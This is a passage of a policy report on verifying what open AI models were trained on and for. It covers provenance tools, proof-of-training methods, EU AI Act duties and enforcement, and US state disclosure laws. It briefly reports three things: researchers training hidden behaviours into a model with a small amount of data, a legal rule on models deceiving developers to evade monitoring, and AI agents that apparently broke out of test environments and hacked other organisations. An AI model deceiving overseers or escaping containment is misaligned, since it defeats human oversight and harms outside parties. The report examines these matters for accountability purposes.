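The tool is fast because Ai2 has indexed the data in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the program goes to where the phrase would appear in the list and checks the entries on either side. It does this for every starting point in the model's answer, finds the longest match from each, and keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by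 relevance. In a test on 98 conversations, the main part of the search took 4.46 seconds on average. It ran on a single machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no GPUs, so an auditor could afford to run the same search.

In one example, Olmo correctly solved a problem from AIME, the mathematics competition, and the tool found a line of its calculation word for word in the post-training data:

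10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

The matching line gives the number of ways to choose four things out of ten, which could appear in the solutions to many problems, so the match does not show that the exam question itself was in the data. An auditor could check by searching the data for the question, and could do the same for every question in a benchmark. This is a much better check for leaked test questions than relying on the developer's own report, although a word-for-word search misses rephrased or translated questions.

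Small changes to a text can defeat the tool. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables and functions. It worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that appear in many unrelated programs.

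Exact matches also do not prove that a document caused an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their tool as a way to explore where a model may have learned something. A model can repeat a sentence it saw once, or one it would have written anyway because many other documents contain something similar.

The data most useful for answering questions about training goals is often a tiny part of the total. The post-training data for the same Olmo model has about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.03% of everything the tool searches. Someone who wants to know why the model refuses certain requests can collect the refusals in that data, count them by subject and read the examples, which requires access to the files but no special tool.

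One published dataset can also be evidence about many models. In a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort (2025) gives the example of LAION-5B, a public image dataset. Many developers used it, so outsiders could audit the pretraining data of many image models at once. Blankvoort also argues that published training code lets people check that a developer did not train a model to censor. That is true only if the censorship is in the code, such as a filter or a reward rule. If it comes from labelled examples, people reading the code might see only that the program loads a file of them.

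### Repeating part of the training

To establish that some data caused a behaviour, a researcher has to change the data, train again and compare the results. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with invented facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, the Olmo study that the Open Source Initiative cites. They measured how well the model learned and remembered the facts.

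Researchers wrote passages about fictional people, places and events, including a government of Mars, so the model could not have learned the facts anywhere else. They took checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo from early, middle and late in pretraining, and checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter version. From each checkpoint, they continued training on Olmo's original data, but replaced a small part of one batch every 100 steps with the new passages. They trained some models on the same passage ten times, some on ten paraphrases of it, and some on the passage only once.

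After every training step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right ending of each of 1,800 test sentences. A third of these repeated a sentence from a passage, a third paraphrased one, and the rest required the model to combine facts from different sentences.

The probability rose sharply each time the model saw a passage and then fell as training continued on other text. The loss followed a regular pattern:

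share of the gain lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ count the steps since the gain peaked, and a is the rate of forgetting. The model therefore lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For the middle checkpoint, a was 0.25 for repeated sentences when the model had seen identical passages and 0.21 when it had seen paraphrases. Identical passages produced a larger gain at first, but the model forgot them faster, so the two groups ended up at a similar level.

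The larger model gained more from each passage than the smaller one. To the researchers' surprise, models from late in pretraining gained no more than those from early on. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may never learn a fact that appears too rarely, because it forgets each appearance before the next one. If so, finding a document in the training data does not show that the model remembers it.

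Chang and colleagues chose Olmo because Ai2 had published its checkpoints, its optimizer states (the running averages that the training program uses to update the weights) and the order of its training data. The Open Source Initiative uses their study to show the value of open source, but its Open Source AI Definition does not require developers to publish any of these. A model could therefore count as open source even if researchers could not do the same study on it.

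The study was about facts, but the same approach would work for training goals. If an auditor suspected that certain preference examples made a model flatter people, they could remove those examples, rerun preference training from the checkpoint before it, and see whether the flattery decreased. A similar experiment on DeepSeek's models could show where their censorship came from, but only if DeepSeek published the post-training data and code.

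Few auditors could afford to repeat the full training of a large model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that checked every model by retraining it would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

Even with the data and code, an auditor who reran the training would not get exactly the same weights, because small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers build up over a long run. The auditor therefore has to decide how much difference to accept, since a strict limit would reject honest developers and a loose one could let a false account through.

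### Proving which data a model came from

Publishing a dataset does not prove that the developer used it, or used nothing else. Researchers have proposed several ways for a developer to prove what data it used without anyone repeating the whole training run. In most of them, the developer commits to a record of the training that it cannot change later, and a verifier checks parts of that record.

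Choi and colleagues call the goal "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer gives the verifier the data in the order the model read it, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks a pair of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first one on the stated data and compares the result with the second:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / average of ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ and ‖W − W₀‖

W₀ is the first checkpoint, W is the developer's second checkpoint and Ŵ is the verifier's version of it. The double bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. Dividing by the distance the weights moved between the two checkpoints allows for differences caused by hardware, which should be small by comparison.

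Because this takes a lot of computation, Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less. Right after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than similar text it has not seen, and the advantage then fades. If the developer lies about which text came between two checkpoints, the model will not show this advantage on the falsely reported text. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, the methods could add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

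This catches developers who leave a large part of their declared data out of training, but it is poor at detecting a small secret addition, because a model trained on all the declared text plus some undeclared text would still have memorised the declared text. That is a serious weakness for checking training goals, because a small amount of data can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues needed only 3,000 example conversations showing a behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones, to train it into a 70-billion-parameter model.

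Spot-checks are better at finding additions, if the developer cannot predict where they will fall. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer saves a checkpoint of the model at regular intervals and publishes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. A random draw decides only afterwards which parts of the training the verifier will repeat. The developer can delete the other checkpoints, which frees a great deal of storage.

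*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and records every step. It takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step and adds both fingerprints, with hashes of the data and the optimizer's state, to a chain of signed records. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the stated data and code produce the recorded change. If the developer altered the weights after the last record, the weights would no longer match the chain.

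If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, the probability of missing all of k false steps is 0.99^k. That is about 90% for 10 false steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Sheshadri and colleagues' fine-tuning on conversations took about 750 steps, so checks at this rate would almost certainly have caught it. A developer could lower the risk further by checking more steps, but that would cost more.

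A verifier can also use the record to check whether the developer used a particular document, which could help settle disputes about copyright or leaked test questions. For private data, the record can reveal that the developer used undeclared data without revealing the data itself. But the practical version depends on the developer not being able to tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. The researchers hide the program's workings to make tampering difficult, and describe the security of this method as an engineering assumption.

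Cryptographers are working on a stricter check, zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), these proofs can show that a model produced a certain answer, that the developer carried out each training step correctly, or that the training or the finished model has a certain property. Proving every training step would be the best evidence of where a model came from, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder than proving a single answer, because training is long, often random and far more complex.

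*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this burden by proving only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor chooses the text, the developer cannot train the model for the test.

| Method | What the developer commits to | What the verifier learns | Reported cost | Largest scale shown |
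|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Data, settings and checkpoints | Whether the stated data roughly matches the training | As little as 1.3% extra computation | Language models of about 1 billion parameters |
| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints of the weights and data at every step | Whether randomly chosen steps used the stated data and code | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion parameters |
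| Kaizen, an earlier zero-knowledge proof | The training calculation | Whether the developer carried out the training steps correctly | About 15 minutes per step | VGG-11, a small image network |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished weights | The model's score on the auditor's text | 131 seconds for the largest model | 13 billion parameters, for the main operations only |

DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take almost 18 days, even for that small image network. Liang and colleagues' method is much faster, but its proof does not cover the training data, so it does not address the main question about open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can already run the auditor's test and see the score, but they cannot see the data.

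The methods that do cover the data have only been demonstrated on models much smaller than the leading ones. Liu and Sharma's largest demonstration used a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the biggest Olmo 3, and it covered pretraining. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to commit to the reward function, the prompts and the answers the model wrote, because the training data alone would not show what the run rewarded. Each proof applies to one exact set of weights, so it does not cover fine-tuned versions.

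## What European law requires of open models, and how it is enforced

The European Union can, at least in principle, make AI developers keep training records and show them to others. Outside researchers can test a model and design ways to check its training records, but they lack this power. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

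The Act treats open models more leniently. Oddly, this means a company that publishes its model's weights often doesn't have to write down what it designed the model to optimise for, though a company that sells access to a closed model does.

### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what a provider must do. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it on the EU market under its own name. A free download counts as offering it, and the rules also apply to companies outside the EU. Article 53 of the Act contains four duties:

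- **Technical documentation.** The provider keeps an up-to-date file on how it built the model and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, on request.
- **Information for companies that build on the model.** They need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly so that they can meet their own duties under the Act.
- **A copyright policy.** The provider must have a way to identify and respect opt-outs by copyright holders.
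- **A public summary of training content.** This follows a template from the AI Office.

The Commission decides which models count as general-purpose mainly by how much computation went into training them. Its guideline figure is more than 10^23 operations, for a model that can produce language, or images or video from text. A common estimate of the computation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

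For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to adjust the weights. Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 5.7 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or 11 times the guideline figure.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computation in this category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model in this category must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not belong in the category.

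Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Those that use another method must persuade the Commission that it is adequate. The Commission's guidelines give its own interpretation of these duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

### What the technical documentation says about training goals

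Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must describe its training methods, its main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also explain where the data came from, how it was selected and filtered, and how the provider checked for unsuitable sources and bias. These requirements are close to the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed, because providers must give reasons as well as facts.

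The wording still allows providers to disclose very little. A provider could write that its model is optimised to predict the next token and then to be helpful and harmless, which is true of most chatbots. The annex does not mention reward functions, their weightings or labelling instructions by name, and it lets the amount of detail vary with the model's size and risk. But reinforcement learning optimises a reward function, so the AI Office would have a strong case for asking to see it.

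For models with systemic risk, the annex also requires, where applicable, a detailed description of how the provider adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This description is the part of the file most likely to include what a company trained its model to refuse.

The public has no right to see any of this documentation. The developer gives the file to the AI Office on request, and national authorities can request information through the Office. Confidentiality has some benefit, since a company may describe its training rewards more frankly to a regulator than to its competitors. But a researcher who finds that a chatbot flatters its users cannot look up whether the developer rewarded flattery.

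Companies that build products on a model receive a different document. According to the European Commission, it covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the technical details needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not cover what the model optimises for, which a bank building an AI adviser on someone else's model might want to know.

### The open-source exemption, step by step

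A provider does not have to prepare either document if its model passes four tests.

1. **The licence must be free and open-source.** It has to let people access, use, modify and share the model. Meta's licence for Llama probably fails, because it forbids some uses and makes the largest companies ask for permission.
2. **The provider must not charge for the model.** The Commission's phrase is "without monetisation".
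3. **The weights, the architecture and information on usage must be public.**
4. **The model must not have systemic risk.** Providers of models in that category have all the duties, however open the release.

A developer outside the EU that passes these tests also doesn't need to appoint an EU representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

None of the tests concerns training code or training data, so a developer can qualify without meeting the Open Source AI Definition. The models that the Act exempts as open source are often what others would call open-weight models with permissive licences. Article 53 does not require a developer that qualifies to write down what its model optimises for, even for the regulator.

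Olmo 3 and DeepSeek V4 got opposite results under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Under the Act, they may well get the same one.

| Question | Olmo 3 32B (Ai2) | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the licence free and open-source? | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes, MIT |
| Can people get the model without paying? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the weights, architecture and usage information public? | Yes | Yes |
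| Does it have systemic risk? | Probably not, at about a ninth of the threshold | Only if it exceeds 10^25 operations or the Commission designates it |
| Must the developer document what it optimises for? | No | No, if there is no systemic risk |
| Must the developer have a copyright policy and publish a summary? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the training code and data public? | Yes | No |

DeepSeek also sells access to V4 on its own servers. This probably does not count as charging for the model, since anyone can download the same weights for free.

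The systemic-risk test is harder to apply from outside the company. DeepSeek's older V3 model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V4 would need roughly three times as much computation to cross the threshold. If V4 crossed it, DeepSeek would have to give the AI Office the full documentation, including the part on alignment.

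The rules are also lenient towards people who modify an open model. The Commission treats them as providers only if their changes take more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then they have to document only those changes. Very little fine-tuning reaches that threshold. Ai2's post-training of Olmo 3 Think took about nine of the 56 days spent training the model, so a company could replace all of Ai2's post-training on the base model with its own and probably stay below the threshold. It could then give the model entirely different goals without having to tell the AI Office.

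This threshold makes sense for copyright, because pretraining uses most of the data. But it is a poor measure of changes to training goals. Sheshadri and colleagues used a few thousand conversations to train hidden behaviours into a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Is the exemption justified?

The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open-source models support research and innovation and that their openness already provides transparency. The first is a good reason to spare small developers paperwork. A university group that had to keep legally required documentation on every model might release fewer models or keep them off the European market. The documentation would add little for a project like Olmo, because Ai2 already publishes Olmo's data, code and checkpoints.

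The exemption mainly takes information away from the AI Office and downstream companies, because the public cannot read the technical documentation of closed models either. The most powerful open models are not exempt, and the Act requires the Commission to adjust the computation threshold used to identify them when technology changes.

The Commission's second reason is much weaker for an open-weight model. People can see the architecture and run the weights, but neither shows what the developer rewarded during training. The documentation of a closed model should include that information.

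Open weights also make mistakes harder to correct, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. This is a reason to ask for documentation before release. The Office can still question an exempt developer, but the developer may never have written down the answers and may have no EU representative to receive the questions.

The exemption seems right for Olmo and too generous for V4. The Act could make the exemption depend on publishing the information that Annex XI requires, in place of the private file. Ai2 could do this almost immediately. DeepSeek published most of its reward rules for R1 without any legal duty, so companies could probably accept this requirement too. The main objection is that a developer with sensitive safety rules might keep its weights private in response, leaving outsiders able to check even less.

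### What the public summary contains

Since the technical documentation is private and many open models are exempt from it, the public summary is often the only account of training that the law guarantees. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* reports that the AI Office's template for the summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training alignment and sorts the data by type of source. Open Future, which had drafted a blueprint for the template, thinks the Office kept the blueprint's structure but required less detail, for example by accepting broad ranges for the size of the data where Open Future wanted exact figures.

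In the template, the provider states which datasets it used, which websites it crawled, what its crawlers are called, whether it used synthetic data, and how it removed illegal content. For websites, it has to list only the top 10% of domains. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope.

A good summary of training content could help someone studying training goals, because it should at least show what kinds of data went into post-training. But it would leave out a reward function written as a program, or the choice to give correctness more weight than pleasing the user, because neither is training content. A provider could fill in every field honestly without explaining what the training was for.

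*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules like these to the nutrition facts on food packaging, and argues more broadly that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A shopper can act on a label by buying something else, but a novelist who learns that a model's training data included "publicly available web content" still does not know whether it included her novels, and can do little about it.

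### How well developers follow the template

At first, the largest developers mostly ignored the template. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were releasing models without meeting even the reduced standard. It quoted the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which named only broad categories such as AI-generated synthetic data. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

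The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin searches for the summaries and grades them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported those figures on 7 August, just after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and another 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab could find none.

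The doubling in four months is progress, but it overstates how many companies started publishing summaries. Microsoft alone accounts for 20 of the 80, many of them for older models in its Phi series. The change among Chinese developers is more striking, because in August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax, and by December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

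The number of missing summaries rose from 20 to 46 over the same period. Companies released new models and the lab may have searched more widely, so the increase does not show that developers became less compliant. The lab calls its list preliminary, and it may be incomplete. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Olmo 3 do not appear on the page, either with or without a summary. Publishing a whole dataset, as Olmo 3's developer did, does not excuse a provider from summarising it.

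Google has the most entries on the missing list, with 14. The list also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out on 5 August 2025, three days too late to get the longer deadline for older models.

#### The grades

The lab gives each summary two grades from A+ to F. The transparency grade measures how fully the provider disclosed what the law requires, and the usefulness grade measures whether people such as copyright holders can act on the information. The graders assess each section of the summary against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice. Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz described the method in a peer-reviewed paper in 2026.

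By December the lab had graded 64 summaries. These are some of the results:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 (Aleph Alpha) | A+ | C+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

Only 15 of the 64 got a B or better for transparency, and 11 did for usefulness. Another 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness, compared with three for transparency. Most providers therefore fill in the form fairly well but tell readers little they can use. Kolibri-1 has the clearest gap, with the top grade for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

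Publishing weights does not seem to make a developer better at summarising its training data. DeepSeek-V4 and Phi-4 are free to download under the MIT licence, but they and the image company Midjourney have the three worst transparency grades, below closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pleias, a small French company, and the Swiss project behind Apertus did far better. The Apertus team keeps a public list of its datasets with their versions, so it can copy most of the answers from its records. DeepSeek's model card names no pretraining dataset, and a company that wants to keep its sources secret cannot write a useful summary of them.

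In August, the AI Accountability Lab described the most common faults. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a web archive that regularly publishes new versions, but didn't say which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. No provider had named the websites it crawled itself, and some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which website owners need to know to block them. Some used vague language, such as Microsoft, which wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, leaving open whether it did so for the model in question.

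The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google covered whole families of models with a single document, even where the models differed significantly. The list of missing summaries is therefore slightly less reliable, because the lab may have overlooked some that exist.

These grades come from one research group, which has strong views and accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. Neither the AI Office nor a court has decided that a summary graded D or F breaks the law. Phi-4's summary was poor, but Microsoft published it early. The company released the model in December 2024, so the summary is not due until August 2027.

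IBM is the most surprising of the companies whose summaries the lab could not find, because it came top of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab found no summary for Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision or 4.2. IBM may have published the same facts in another form, or put the summary somewhere hard to find. But the Act requires this particular document, so a high score on the index would not excuse IBM if it has not published one in the required form.

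### What the AI Office can do

The Act phased in its rules for general-purpose models over two years:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties start to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must also comply |

For the first year, the AI Office promised to work with companies that had signed the Code of Practice and not to count incomplete implementation at the start against them. It can now demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below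 €500 million, so a smaller developer's maximum fine can be well above 3% of its turnover.

Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that on 20 July the Commission adopted detailed rules for enforcement proceedings, which cover access to models through an API. This access would let the Office run the same kind of behavioural tests as outsiders, but to check a training summary it would have to request the company's data records.

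#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A week later, on 27 July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into medical devices, but not those for general-purpose models, though many headlines described it as a delay of the Act. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* records 11 changes to the Act and concludes that none rolled back a rule that already applied. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published a week after the Omnibus took effect, lists the same duties for general-purpose models as before: documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the Omnibus was being negotiated that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers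 over these models.

The Omnibus made a small change affecting the Code of Practice: it removed the Commission's option to approve a code through a formal legal act. The reason given is that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies (Council of the EU, 2026). Providers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision to more of the products built on these models. Under the new text, the Commission should give the Office enough permanent expert staff.

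### Enforcement so far

The AI Office first used its new powers three weeks after getting them. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

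Borak (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, with questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked how they comply with EU copyright rules. The companies included developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored earlier informal questions. A company that does not reply gets a second request, and can face a fine if it ignores that one too.

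This may be why several Chinese developers published summaries between August and December. But the Commission has not named the companies it wrote to, and some of the developers may already have been preparing theirs.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against any provider of a general-purpose model. The first is likely to concern the behaviour of AI agents during tests rather than training records. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to investigate both companies, after AI agents from each broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer. The Commission sent the companies questions in October and says it is still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expect proceedings to open in December or January. The Act exempts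 research activities, so the companies could argue that it does not cover what happened during internal tests.

It makes sense for the AI Office to deal with hacking before paperwork, especially since it has few staff. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of the Office's staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which has only recently begun to meet. With so few staff, the Office cannot read the full documentation of every model on the market, and it is unlikely to prioritise training summaries from small open-source projects.

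Outsiders can report problems, but the official channels do not suit every complaint. The European Commission opened one for people with complaints about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, and another for companies that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that users of either channel must identify themselves. Neither seems designed for someone like a photographer who wants to report that a downloadable model has no training summary.

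The third channel is a whistleblower tool that accepts anonymous reports from people who work with a provider. It could matter most for training goals, because an engineer who has seen the reward code can tell whether the company described it honestly to the AI Office.

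## How the United States and China supervise training data and model goals

European law mostly requires developers to document what they did and lets them choose their models' goals. A government can also tell developers what a model should say or value, for example by dictating a company's instructions to labellers as well as making the company publish them. California and New York have passed disclosure laws, while the US federal government sets political conditions on the models it buys. China prescribes values for public chatbots and can also make developers show training records to regulators, but not to the public.

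### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has the widest reach of the American disclosure laws. Since 1 January 2026, developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians have had to post a summary of its training data on their websites, even if the system is free. The requirement covers systems released since 2022, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but it has no threshold for company size or computation and no exemption for open models. Ai2, which already publishes Olmo's training data, apparently must post the same kind of summary as OpenAI.

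The summary must address 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, when the developer collected them and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. A few topics relate to training goals. The developer must explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why it cleaned or modified them, and must state the types of labels in any labelled data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so the summary should also cover preference data. But a developer could probably satisfy the rule on labels by writing that workers marked one of two answers as better. It would not have to publish the instructions those workers followed, and the law does not mention reward functions.

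AB 2013 also treats people who substantially modify a system as developers, and fine-tuning counts if it materially changes how the system performs. Someone who fine-tuned a downloaded Llama to favour a political party and offered it to Californians would have to publish a summary of the training data. The same person would probably have no obligations under the AI Act, because the change would be too small to count. It is less clear whether the summary would also have to cover the data Meta used to train Llama, because one part of AB 2013 refers to data "used by the developer" and another to datasets used in the system's development.

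The first summaries were not very informative. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named a specific training dataset. Another law firm, ECJ, explains that legislators replaced an earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset" with one for a "high-level summary" because they recognised that a developer's choice of data might itself be a trade secret. ECJ still doubts that a single summary of all the datasets is enough, since a list of sources would not show who supplied which dataset.

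The law contains no penalty of its own. A state assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

### Laws for the largest developers

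California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risk and apply to far fewer companies. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers that release such a model must publish a transparency report with its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

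None of these documents has to describe the training data, the reward functions or how the developer wants the model to behave in general. SB 53's incident rules come closest to covering training goals. A developer must tell the state if a model deceives the developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception would be important evidence that training had gone wrong, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

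Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights triggers the same duties as deploying a closed model, because the law's definition of deployment includes giving others a model to copy or modify. But many open models were trained with far too little computation to qualify as frontier models. DeepSeek V3 used roughly a thirtieth of the threshold and Olmo 3 about a ninetieth. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably isn't covered either, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

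Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. According to the law firm Steptoe, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and would have made public the risk assessments for models that developers use internally, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

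*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the RAISE Act's requirements as similar to those of California's SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

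| | AB 2013 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers generative AI to the public or substantially modifies it | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, much as in SB 53 |
| Account of training data | Yes, a high-level summary | No | No |
| Account of training goals | Only the datasets' purpose and types of labels | No | No |
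| Exemption for open models | None | None | None |
| Penalty | None of its own | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with a court challenge on appeal | In force | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Federal politicians have tried to override state laws like these. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order singled out laws that make models alter truthful answers, and laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and AB 2013 was still in force at the end of November 2026.

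A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives has proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set disclosure requirements for high-impact models, covering where the data comes from and how developers train the models. The FTC could choose to include reward functions in those requirements.

### "Unbiased" models for the US government

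In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

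Vendors can meet the order's condition that judgements be visible by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. OpenAI, for example, could point to its Model Spec. A vendor can therefore keep a contested value judgement if it discloses that judgement, which makes the second principle partly a disclosure rule.

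Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card, which often summarises the training process, known risks and test results
- tutorials or guides for users
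- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

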